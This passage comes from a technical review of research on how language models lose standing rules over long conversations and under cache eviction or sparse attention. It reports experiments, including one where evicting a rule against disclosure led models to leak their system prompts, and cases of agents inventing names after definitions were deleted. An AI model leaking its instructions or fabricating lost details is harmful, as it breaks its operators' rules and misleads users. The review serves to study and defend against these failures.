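- Twenty extra descriptions of monitoring tools, with a similar structure and somewhat greater length but no content about cloud operations or security. This arm separates the number of added tokens from their content.

Almost every combination of model, arm and depth has 30 sessions. The table gives the percentage of summaries that obeyed a rule.

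| Model and rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| The same, with cloud tools added | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
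| The same, with cloud tools added | 10 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, audit tag | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73 to 33 percent, while every summary contained the incident number. Google's Gemma 4 31B barely declined. It broke the rule twice in 363 sessions, both times with the cloud tools added, and Gamage does not know why.

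Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist, but the results for individual rules support a narrower claim. In Mistral, compliance fell steeply for two of the five prohibitions, both on formatting that models tend to use in technical summaries. The ban on "however" still held in every summary at turn 25. In Qwen, only the bullet-point rule collapsed, and the audit tag, a requirement, was missing from more than half of the summaries at every depth. How strongly a rule conflicts with what the model does by default may matter more than whether it forbids or requires something.

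Gamage tried to exclude difficulty as an explanation by rating both the incident-number rule and the bullet-point rule as hard. But a model can copy the incident number from its own earlier replies, which makes that rule easy to keep once the model has started following it.

This copying may also explain part of the decline. A reply with bullet points stays in the context, where the model can imitate it in later replies. Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot separate imitation from diluted attention, and suggests testing this by giving models a history of perfectly obedient replies. If imitation is the main cause, compaction could help models follow a prohibition by removing earlier violations, but make them less likely to follow a requirement by removing earlier examples of compliance.

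The added tool descriptions were meant to show the effect of dilution, but the results were mixed. At turn 5, they raised the average context from about 2,600 to 12,600 tokens, and Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule dropped from 60 to 10 percent. Mistral's dropped from 73 to 50 percent, but from turn 10 onwards the extra 10,000 tokens made little difference. In a regression over about 4,000 trials, token count predicted failure but turn count did not.

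The padding arm suggests that content, rather than length, causes most of the extra failures. The monitoring tools reproduced 38 percent of the extra failures that the cloud tools caused in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of those in Llama 3.3 70B. This agrees with the *LongGuard* result on competing text. But Gamage ran the padding arm only on these two models, and recorded results for individual rules only for Mistral, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma. The control therefore did not cover the models in which the gap between prohibitions and requirements appeared.

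The only result for the other eight models is the share of sessions in which they broke at least one rule. Without added tools, Llama's share rose from 3 percent at turn 5 to 47 percent at turn 25. GPT-4.1's share fell from 10 to 3 percent over the same turns, after a peak of 33 percent at turn 20. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every session, even at turn 5, so length cannot be the reason.

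Gamage uses formatting rules in place of security rules throughout, arguing that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames", and proposes testing real security rules next. Even if the structure is the same, a model could well treat a ban on disclosure as more important than a ban on bullets. Refusals of harmful requests differ even more from the tested rules, because they come largely from training and Gamage chose rules that safety training does not cover.

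The model also read the rules from a file, although the paper often describes them as system-prompt instructions. Many developers train models to give system prompts more authority than tool output, so a model might follow the same rules for longer if they were in the system prompt.

### Longer conversations and changing rules

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models kept following rules over 50-turn conversations. The 1,446 rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns", came from real chats. Simulated users stated the rules and then asked everyday questions, and a judge model checked every reply. In a separate test, the judge wrongly marked about 12 percent of rule-following answers as violations, which lowers the scores but should not by itself make them decline over a conversation.

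The average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26 percent by turn 50 when the first turn stated a single rule. It fell by 38 percent with three rules stated together and by 63 percent with three rules added one at a time, though in the last case later replies also had more rules to satisfy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, lost at most 12 percent with a single rule.

When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy jumped back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation does not in itself stop a model from following a rule. Accuracy depends on how far back the rule is, or on how many replies since then could have started to break it. Accuracy fell faster after the new rule than it had after the first, which suggests that the length of the conversation still has some effect.

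When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software kept only a sliding window of it, so a rule from the first turn could have dropped out. Any failures after that would be due to deletion.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found much less decline. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one rule and up to 12 turns of related conversation. On average, the models satisfied both the rule and the current request in 90.9 percent of cases at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. They also tested six of the models with number, format and logic rules, and compliance fell from 94.4 percent at turn 12 to 90.3 percent at turn 50. Most of the models in SEQUOR were smaller or older, which may explain much of the difference, but the two benchmarks also use different rules.

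After each failure, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation and asked the model to state the rule. The model stated it correctly in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the share without it was still 84 percent. Some of these failures have little to do with memory. At turn 50, the models recalled every number rule but broke about a fifth of them, always by miscounting something in their own reply.

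A violation after compression therefore does not show that the rule was lost, unless the study also checks retention.

### Number of rules, length of input

A long session usually brings more rules as well as more text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) varied the two separately. In the first experiment, five models were asked to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94 percent of essays with 10 rules, 24 percent with 40, and none with 80.

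That measure is strict, because a model that follows each rule 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in only 20 percent of essays. If failures were independent, Sonnet 5's results would mean that it followed each rule 99.4 percent of the time with 10 rules and 96.5 percent of the time with 40. Adherence to each rule falls, but far less than the share of perfect essays does.

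Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this improved adherence in two models by 5 to 7 percentage points, reduced it in two others by 2 to 9, and made no clear difference in Sonnet 5. So we can't say in general how much using a file instead of a system prompt affected Gamage's results.

The second experiment lengthened the input from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, but it tested whether models recalled facts about a fictional world, not whether they followed rules. Recall was nearly perfect up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku's recall ranged from 38 to 87 percent depending on how the same facts were laid out. When a question contained a false claim, models declined to answer more often as the input neared their limit. Sonnet 5 declined in 15 percent of cases at 2,000 tokens and 79 percent at 512,000.

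CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,899 tasks with inputs of different lengths. They require models to apply unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a drone fleet. Ten models released in 2025 solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and all five models for which the paper discusses length did worse with longer inputs. This is consistent with an effect of length but doesn't isolate it, because the tasks differ at each length and a longer manual may be harder to apply.

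The tests differ in what they place deep in the input:

| Test | What stands at a distance from the reply | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A fact, at chosen positions | Other passages or pairs |
| Chroma | A fact, at 11 positions | Surrounding text |
| Zhang and colleagues | The task, in the middle or at the end | Filler |
| Gamage | Eight rules, always read at turn 2 | Turns and tool descriptions |
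| Canaverde and colleagues | Rules from the first turn or from later turns | Turns and, in some tests, rules |
| Zhu and Yuan | One rule from the start | Turns |
| Eliav, first experiment | Nothing, since the prompt is short | Rules |
| Eliav, second experiment | A fact, at three depths | Reference text |
| Dou and colleagues | Rules and knowledge, at no controlled depth | The whole task |

None of these experiments tests the same standing rule at several depths in an input of fixed length. In the conversation tests, an earlier rule also has more replies after it, so position, age and imitation change together. The inputs are also fairly short. Gamage's sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, and behaviour at that length is weak evidence of how a model would treat a rule in an inbox of several hundred thousand tokens.

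### Restating the rule

If distance weakens a rule, repeating it near the end should help. Gamage writes that restating the rules restores compliance, and recommends doing so at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen, based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below 50 percent. But none of the three arms restated the rules, so the experiment did not test this recommendation.

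Zhu and Yuan tested this by giving the model its rule again after a failure. This fully repaired 53 percent of failures in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest share, and 100 percent in GPT-5.4-mini, which had only two. Across all the models, about 49 of the 79 failures disappeared. Some of those might have disappeared after any small change to the prompt, since the test included only cases that had already gone wrong.

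Zhang's group added a second copy of the maths problem and found that its position mattered. With 8,000 tokens of filler, a second copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their normal score. A second copy in the middle helped less. Qwen 2.5-7B solved 4 percent of the problems with one copy in the middle, 4 percent with two in the middle, and 94 percent with one in the middle and one at the end. The attention arithmetic alone would not predict this difference, because in the worked example a second copy roughly doubles the rule's share of attention in a long input wherever the copy is placed, unless the model also scores recent tokens higher.

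At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end was less reliable. It fully restored MiMo-v2-Flash's score, from 8 to 96 percent, but two of the four models tested stayed 10 to 12 points below their normal scores. Zhang's group presents the copy as a diagnostic, not a remedy, because it changes repetition, prominence and position at once.

An early copy can also help because the model can use it while processing the rest of the input. Liu and colleagues stated the key both before and after the list of pairs. The longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo then found every value in the list of 300, compared with 45.6 percent at its worst position without the early copy. The same change hardly affected accuracy on the questions about Wikipedia passages.

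Reminders can cause errors when rules change. In 35 test cases, Zhu and Yuan had the user update or withdraw a rule while the software kept repeating the old version. The models followed the outdated rule in 74 percent of cases, and in none once the software updated its list. Yue's instruction applied only until she approved the deletions. Software that kept repeating it after that could have stopped the agent from making the deletions she had just approved.

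## Experiments that delete parts of the cache

Models follow some rules less reliably in longer inputs, even without compression. Eviction experiments can rule out length as the explanation because they use the same model and prompt at every compression ratio.

Chen and colleagues tested five eviction policies: StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm. None of them accounts for where one instruction ends and the next begins.

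### How the policies choose

StreamingLLM selects tokens by position alone. It deletes everything between the first four tokens of the input and a window of the most recent ones. It keeps the first four because models attend to them heavily.

H2O, SnapKV and TOVA score a token by the attention it receives from later tokens, but they differ in which later tokens count. H2O counts all of them. In the version that Chen's group tested, the score of token $i$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens is the average

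$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-i+1}\sum_{t=i}^{n} a_{t,i}$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$. SnapKV counts only the last few tokens of the prompt, its observation window, and chooses once, before the model begins to answer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, put the useful size of such a window at about 25 tokens, because a query also encodes its own position and older queries no longer reflect where the model is attending. TOVA counts only the latest token. During generation it deletes one entry per step, so a brief dip in attention is enough to lose a token permanently, as *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out.

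K-Norm needs no attention scores. It deletes the tokens with the longest key vectors, since long keys tend to receive little attention.

Scores like these can favour one part of a prompt even when every part matters equally. Suppose each token in a 200-token prompt gets a weight of 0.05 from each of the ten tokens after it and 0.001 from each token further on. Ignoring the attention a token gives to itself, H2O scores token 10 at about 0.004 and token 180 at about 0.026. Both get the same attention from their neighbours, but the average for token 10 includes 180 distant tokens that hardly attend to it. SnapKV has a similar bias when it compresses a system prompt before the user has written anything, because its window then lies in the last instruction, whose tokens mostly attend to each other.

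### Some instructions fail sooner than others

Chen's group tested Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a demand to answer in a particular language. The group compressed only the prompt that contained the instructions.

Under StreamingLLM, the models almost always answered in the right language at low compression ratios, but in prompts with several instructions their accuracy on this task collapsed quickly as the ratio rose. Accuracy on other kinds of instruction declined more slowly. To compare the rates, the researchers ranked the kinds of instruction by accuracy without compression and again at each ratio. The ranking would have stayed the same if accuracy had declined at the same rate for every kind, but it changed, and it did so at lower ratios in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one.

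Difficulty explains part of this, because a hard instruction can fail even when it is alone in the prompt. Chen's group attribute the rest to eviction bias, in which a policy deletes a larger share of one instruction than of another. Comparing single-instruction with multi-instruction prompts cannot prove this on its own, because the prompts themselves differ. Results also varied with the policy and the model, so a compression ratio that is safe for one combination may be unsafe for another.

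### Why the disclosure rule failed first

The test in which models leaked their system prompt gives more direct evidence of bias. The system prompt began with a rule against disclosure, followed by a directive from the same set of 541. The researchers measured leakage by how much of the directive's text reappeared when the user asked for the instructions. In separate runs, the user made the request the directive covered, to test whether the model still obeyed the directive.

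Under most policies, the directive still worked well at very high compression ratios, but the rule against disclosure soon failed as compression increased. These policies had kept a high percentage of the directive's cache entries and deleted more of the rule's. The imbalance was greatest for StreamingLLM and SnapKV, which were also the most likely to leak.

For example, suppose the rule has 80 tokens, the directive after it has 120, and StreamingLLM compresses the cache at a ratio of 0.4. It keeps 120 of the 200 entries, the first four and the last 116. The last 116 all belong to the directive, so only four of the rule's 80 entries remain.

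Chen's group calls eviction fair if it keeps the same share of each instruction. Their fair version of StreamingLLM still keeps the first four tokens, then divides the other 116 places in the cache between the rule and the directive in proportion to how many tokens each has left. The rule has 76 left and the directive has 120, so the rule gets $116 \times 76/196 = 45$ places and the directive gets 71.

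| Compression ratio | Entries kept | Standard: rule kept | Standard: directive kept | Fair: rule kept | Fair: directive kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 50% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 5% | 97% | 61% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 5% | 63% | 41% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

The standard columns fit the rise and fall in leakage. At 0.4, the model still has nearly all of the directive but almost none of the instruction not to recite it. At 0.9, only 16 tokens of the directive are left.

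With the order reversed, so that the directive came first and the rule second, the models' adherence to the directive fell quickly instead. Position must therefore explain much of why a prohibition failed and the directive survived in the original order. The original result alone could seem to support Gamage's claim that prohibitions decay while requirements persist.

TOVA tended to keep more of the rule whichever instruction came first. Chen's group speculate that commanding language may attract attention. K-Norm deleted the two instructions most evenly, with a slight preference for keeping earlier text, but the model still leaked and disobeyed a great deal. A policy can therefore keep equal shares of both instructions and still lose the words that carry their meaning.

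### Two repairs and their costs

The two repairs are protecting chosen tokens and fair eviction. To test the first, the researchers exempted from eviction the phrase that told the model not to disclose anything and to reply only with a fixed refusal. They deleted other tokens instead, so the compression ratio stayed the same.

To measure the benefit, they added half the gain in directive accuracy to half the drop in leakage. A score of 0.22 could mean, for example, that leakage fell by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 while accuracy stayed the same. These are the averages for ratios from 0.4 to 0.7:

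| Policy | Protected phrase, Llama3 | Protected phrase, Qwen2.5 | Fair eviction, Llama3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

StreamingLLM gains most, as expected, since its policy has the crudest bias. All twenty numbers are positive, but five are smaller than the spread the researchers report with them. When the researchers included ratios down to 0.1, fair eviction made K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5.

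Besides equal shares, the fair versions of SnapKV, H2O and TOVA introduce a second change: they choose which of an instruction's tokens to keep using scores based only on tokens within that instruction. Either change could have produced the improvement from fair eviction.

Both repairs slightly reduce adherence to the directive, because each cache entry kept for the rule leaves one fewer for the directive. They also add milliseconds to the compression step, more for the protected phrase than for fair eviction, but hardly affect the speed at which the model writes. The more serious drawback is that someone has to mark the phrase or the boundaries between instructions. A developer can do that for a fixed system prompt, but in a running conversation the software would first have to detect that a sentence in the middle of a user's message is a standing rule.

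Evicting an equal share of every instruction is also a crude goal, because a one-line ban on deleting files would lose the same percentage of its tokens as a page of advice on tone, and half of "do not delete anything until I confirm" may be useless. Chen's group also tested settings between standard and fair eviction. For StreamingLLM, they counted how often each setting was unbeaten, meaning that no other setting produced both less leakage and better compliance with the directive. Standard eviction was unbeaten in 45 percent of cases and fully fair eviction in 75 percent, so some bias was occasionally the better choice.

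### Losing the ends of the prompt

In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, Garcia (2026) found a more basic failure, in which the model lost the ability to answer at all rather than a single instruction. The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-3B on 162 questions about documents, with prompts of about 1,920 tokens, and compared seven policies, one of which deleted tokens at random. The score, F1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

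With the full cache, the model scored 0.315. The best deletion policy scored 0.038, even when it kept 512 entries, about 27 percent of the prompt. Many answers were loops of repeated fragments. Garcia traces this to the loss of tokens at the ends of the prompt, which contain the system instruction, the question and the markers between speakers. Using attention scores to choose which tokens to keep did not prevent this loss. In a small pilot, the first token received about 75 percent of the attention that went to the start of the prompt, and the tokens around it received less than the average token.

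Garcia then reserved 10 percent of the cache for each end of the prompt:

| Cache of 256 entries | F1 |
|---|---|
| H2O, no reserved places | 0.038 |
| LRU, no reserved places | 0.011 |
| LRU, 52 places reserved at the start | 0.175 |
| LRU, 52 places reserved at the end | 0.191 |
| LRU, 26 places reserved at each end | 0.283 |
| Random deletion, 26 places reserved at each end | 0.250 |
| Full cache | 0.315 |

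LRU deletes the entries that the model has gone longest without using. When both ends of the cache were protected, even random deletion recovered about 80 percent of the full-cache score, so protecting the ends mattered far more than the method of choosing which other entries to delete. The pattern held in nine other models, although the collapse was much milder in Qwen3.5-27B, where most layers use linear attention and have no entries to delete.

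The policies as released are less dangerous than the near-zero scores suggest. Garcia inspected the published code of H2O, SnapKV and two other policies and found that all four keep a window of recent tokens, which would normally contain the question. The experiment removed that window. A policy modelled on StreamingLLM also scored only 0.027, which is hard to explain because it should have kept the question in its own window of recent tokens.

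The guard protects only standing rules at the edges of the input. With a cache of 256 entries, it covers 26 tokens at the start, which is enough for the one-line system instruction in these tests but not for the long system prompts of many real applications. It does not protect a rule that a user types halfway through a session. Garcia suggests that conversations would need a guard at the start of every turn, but did not test this.

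### Eviction before the next request

A rule such as Yue's has to stay in the cache from when she states it until a deletion comes up. Most tests of eviction make this too easy because they compress a prompt that already includes the question, so SnapKV can keep whatever the question's tokens attend to.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, measured how much recall depends on whether the question is in the input before eviction. They wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds in which a user mentions facts in passing, such as a drug allergy or a food to avoid completely, among requests for reminders and weather reports. Qwen2.5-7B then had to recall these facts with 20 percent of its cache. Recall was 97 percent with the full cache. With SnapKV, it was 83 percent when the question came before eviction and 1 percent when it came after. Recall fell to zero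 with H2O, StreamingLLM and the other policies.

This is partly because the 20 percent budget left little room for the fact. The cache was divided into about 161 blocks of eight tokens, and the budget kept 32 of them. The first and latest tokens took about 25 of those, which left seven for everything else. H2O ranked the blocks containing the fact between 16th and 59th, above the middle of the list but well outside the top seven. Recall rose to 43 percent when the policy kept 40 percent of the cache, to 80 percent when it kept 60 percent, and to 97 percent when it kept 80 percent, which saved little memory.

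These results seem to conflict with those of DeLise and Cromelin, whose models often identified a code after its entry had left the cache. But their models only had to choose among four options, and a faint trace of the code may be enough for that, whereas Zhu's test required the model to produce the drug's name.

In 99 percent of the failures, the model asked the user for the missing fact. A lost rule would probably be harder for the model to notice. When a user asks about allergies, the model can tell that an allergy is relevant, but it can't tell from a request to clear out newsletters that the user once said to wait.

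Agents sometimes invent replacements for information that was deleted from the cache. In *PACE* (2026), agents had to write code that used definitions from earlier in the session. With SnapKV, they passed 2 of 75 checks, and their answers were well-formed Python with invented names. SnapKV had deleted the definitions one turn after they appeared, while the agent was working on an unrelated step. With H2O, the agents passed 30 checks, but most of their answers still missed details such as how to round a number. Those details are effectively requirements, so this is some of the closest evidence on how eviction affects instructions in a running session.

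Waiting before deleting helps. In *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested search agents that deleted 80 percent of the cache for each completed step, without writing a summary. On a task that required collecting many facts into a table, Qwen3.5-4B scored 44.6 with no deletion and about 24 when it deleted immediately after each step. It scored 37.3 when it waited one more step and used the attention from that step to choose what to delete. That attention can show which search results the agent is using, but it would not show that a prohibition will matter fifty steps later.

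The experiments with search agents did not test whether rules survive eviction, because the software exempted the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's question. *TRACE* (2026) shows that such an exemption limits how much memory eviction can save. On a benchmark of tool use, tool descriptions made up 79 to 92 percent of the fixed text at the start. Evicting only the tools' results was safe but saved little memory, and success collapsed when eviction also removed descriptions at random. Keeping only the descriptions that the task needed was enough to prevent the collapse, but a real system has to predict which those are.

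### Longer inputs and real deployments

Eviction would save the most memory on inputs of 32,000 tokens or more. The 2026 studies test retrieval and question answering at that length, but no study yet seems to test whether models follow standing rules under eviction on inputs that long.

The retrieval results suggest that eviction does more damage on longer inputs. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with 90 percent of its cache entries deleted by KVzip, a policy that doesn't use the question to choose what to delete. On a set of long-input tasks, the model scored 67 at 64,000 tokens, versus 86 with the full cache. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 45, versus 80. Doubling the length lowered the full-cache score by about 6 points and the score under eviction by 22, so most of the extra loss came from eviction.

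Garcia planted facts in 64,000 tokens of text and kept 6.3 percent of the cache. When the policy protected both ends of the text and used LRU to select the other tokens to keep, Qwen3-4B found facts near the start as well as it did with the full cache, but almost none in the middle. Gemma-3-4B matched its full-cache score of 0.803 under a policy that lets each attention head keep different tokens, so a model can still find facts after heavy eviction at this length, at least with that kind of policy.

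The evidence that eviction sharpens a model's attention is weaker. *Make Each Token Count* argues that a full cache is not always ideal and trains a policy to score tokens by whether they are worth keeping. In Garcia's tests at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.086 with protected eviction and 0.077 with the full cache. The higher score with eviction fits the prediction, but with 58 questions, a difference this small could be due to chance.

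Chen's group also tested longer prompts, made of examples for a question-sorting task and a more forceful rule against disclosure. At 1,000 to 2,000 words, the results resembled the earlier ones. At 2,000 to 3,000 words, the rise in leakage was weaker. At 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked the prompt before the researchers had deleted anything, so deletion could not explain the leakage. To measure harm from eviction, a longer experiment therefore needs a rule that the model follows reliably before any eviction.

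Another limit is that the tested models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, are small, date from 2024, and were not trained with cache entries missing. A model trained with eviction might learn to pass a rule's content on to later tokens, as the sliding-window models in DeLise and Cromelin's test may have done with the code. *Random Attention* (2026) names two research groups that added eviction to training in 2026, but their work concerns long reasoning, where the prompt is a few hundred tokens and usually stays in the cache.

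Mao and colleagues, who promote their own method, describe two obstacles that help explain why standard serving software rarely evicts tokens. First, the fast attention code in production systems never saves the attention scores that H2O and SnapKV need. Second, serving software such as vLLM stores the cache in blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. If a policy deletes 14,400 of 16,000 tokens, the remaining 1,600 may be scattered over nearly all of the 1,000 blocks, so the software recovers almost no memory. Garcia confirmed that vLLM evicts no tokens by default.

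"Eviction" can have a second meaning in product documentation. In NVIDIA's documentation for its TensorRT-LLM software, it means removing blocks that later requests might have reused. The software then recomputes those blocks from the text, which takes time but loses no instructions.

Researchers have begun to remove these obstacles. *AgentKV* (2026) describes a system that packs together the entries left after eviction, returns the freed memory, and keeps the compressed cache across an agent's tool calls and later turns. This would make eviction usable in long sessions, where standing rules matter most.

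Developers who adopt such systems will need to test whether the model still follows rules. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) warns that users can't always see the errors and recommends checking accuracy at the exact compression ratio in use. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) sets a statistical limit on the share of requests that eviction makes worse. But if the limit is 5 percent of requests and a prohibition on deleting files matters in only 1 percent, the model could break that prohibition every time it matters and stay within the limit.

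## Tests of models with sparse, compressed or linear attention

Researchers can switch off eviction to measure its effect, but they can't switch off sparse, compressed or linear attention in a model trained with it, so they need other comparisons. They can impose a sparse pattern on a model trained with full attention and control which text it can attend to. Developers can also train pairs of models that differ only in their attention, but they have mostly tested such pairs on finding facts rather than following rules.

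### Forcing a model to read the wrong evidence

Ren and colleagues divided each prompt into blocks of 128 tokens and directly controlled which blocks the model could read. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3). In one task, the models looked up the value stored under a key in a long list. In the other, they judged whether scientific evidence supports a claim.

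For each question, the researchers forced the block with the right evidence into the selection, then did the same with a block of wrong evidence. They measured the wrong answer's margin,

$$M = \log p(\text{wrong answer}) - \log p(\text{correct answer})$$

and compared the two runs. With two compression ratios, this gave 16 combinations of model, task and ratio. In 13 of them, the margin was clearly higher when the model read the wrong evidence, and in none was it clearly lower. When the researchers replayed the model's own selection as a check, no answer changed.

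The paper's abstract describes this as a change in "output decisions", but the tables report margins, which can rise considerably without changing the model's answer. The effect also depended on the task. On the claims, the largest increase was 2.08, in Qwen3, which makes the odds of the wrong answer eight times as high. On the lookup task, no increase exceeded 0.13, which would raise those odds by 14 percent. So a selector's choice can change the margin a great deal, but the rest of the input sometimes makes up for a bad choice.

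### Three cards that differ in one token

The group then tested whether sparse attention gives a text more or less influence than full attention does. They wrote three cards, each exactly one block (128 tokens) long. One card had the label of the correct answer in the middle of blank filler tokens, another had the label of a wrong answer in the same place, and the third contained only filler. Every prompt included all three cards, in each of the six possible orders, and the researchers rotated the labels so that a preference for one label could not affect the result.

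They first recorded which cards the selector chose when left alone. These are the shares for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over compression ratios of 0.25 and 0.5:

| Model and task | Correct card | Wrong card | Filler card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, lookup | 76% | 76% | 47% |
| Llama, lookup | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen3, claims | 78% | 78% | 52% |
| Llama, claims | 79% | 79% | 67% |

A random selector would have kept each card about 62 percent of the time. A single meaningful token raised a card 26 to 29 points above filler in Qwen3, but only 8 to 13 points in Llama. The selector did not distinguish between the correct and the wrong label, as expected, because it scores how well a block matches the query, not whether the block is right. Such a selector might also keep a rule and a sentence that contradicts it equally often.

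The preference for meaningful text may weaken under heavier compression. On the lookup task, Qwen3 kept the labelled card 99 percent of the time at a ratio of 0.25. If both ratios count equally in the average of 76 percent, it kept the card only about 52 percent of the time at a ratio of 0.5, close to the 50 percent of all blocks it kept at that ratio.

### Comparing the cards' influence under full attention

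To measure influence, the researchers gave the model a fixed set of blocks plus one card. The margin with the wrong card minus the margin with the filler card is the influence of the wrong label under sparse attention. Under full attention the model reads every block, so there they replaced the wrong label with filler and left everything else in place. The result is the difference between the two:

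$$\Delta = (M_{\text{wrong}} - M_{\text{filler}})_{\text{sparse}} - (M_{\text{wrong}} - M_{\text{filler}})_{\text{full}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the wrong label had more influence under sparse attention. A second version replaced the single labels with cards with real evidence.

| Model and task | One label, ratio 0.25 | One label, 0.5 | One label, 0.75 | Real evidence, 0.25 | Real evidence, 0.5 |
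|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, lookup | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.93 | −2.15 | −2.01 |
| Llama, lookup | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Qwen3, claims | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −1.36 | −1.95 |
| Llama, claims | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.37 | −0.36 |

With a single label, the sign of the effect varies across models and tasks, and in Qwen3 it also changes as the compression ratio rises. Ren's group had planned three tests that pooled all the results, and none found an effect. The group attributes this to positive and negative effects cancelling, and says average benchmark scores could hide such shifts in the same way. Cancellation is probably only part of the explanation, because the eight single-label values at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 average −0.29, not zero. If the pooled tests could detect only increases, like the later tests of single combinations, they would have missed an overall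 decrease.

Heavier compression gave the wrong label more influence in three of the four rows. The paper states twice that this happened in all four, but its table shows that the label's influence fell for Qwen3 on the claims.

The results with real evidence are more consistent. All eight values are negative, and seven are clearly below zero, but each is based on only 16 questions. Misleading passages therefore had less influence than under full attention, although the paper's introduction warns that a sparse model could amplify them. The group also tested two eviction policies, which reduced how often a misleading passage misled the model by 10 to 16 percentage points for Qwen3 and about 1 point for Qwen2.5.

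The results for real passages cover only misleading ones, so they don't show that compression made the models more discerning. A model that took in less of all its input would produce the same numbers.

The two sides of the comparison also differ in a way unrelated to sparsity. Under sparse attention, the model read only one card at a time, so nothing in view contradicted the wrong label, whereas under full attention the correct card was in view throughout. The group's check at zero compression cannot measure the effect of this difference, because no card is missing there.

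Ren's group attribute the mixed signs to two opposing effects of selection, which increases the influence of the blocks it keeps but removes links through the blocks it drops. The evidence for the second effect is weak. When the researchers isolated the wrong card from all other blocks under full attention, its influence fell from 4.48 to zero. But if no other token can attend to the card, its influence must be zero. The experiment does not show that a card loses influence when the selector drops other blocks, so it remains untested whether a rule loses influence when a definition it depends on is dropped.

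All of these results concern the evidence needed to answer a question, and they come from small models that were not trained with the sparse pattern. Developers' own comparisons avoid the training problem because they use models that were trained with the sparse pattern.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, has changed its mind twice. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 mixed linear attention with some full-attention layers. In October 2025, it released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax (2025) gave its reasons in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

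During the development of Text-01, the mixed design looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and long documents. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The team built a proxy test for this weakness that was easier to run, and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention. They did not know whether the proxy test would still predict performance in an even larger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses that no test had revealed.

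For M2, the team also tried a mixture with sliding-window layers, which read only the most recent tokens. This is a cruder restriction than an indexer's. Once a rule has left the window, such a layer cannot read it at any later step, however relevant it becomes, and only the full-attention layers can still look it up. The team continued training several versions for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The technical report on the M2 series, by MiniMax (2026), compares the result with full attention:

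| Test | Full attention | With sliding-window layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Before instruction training** | | |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding several planted facts, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Finding the most common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| The same, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating from a rare language with reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
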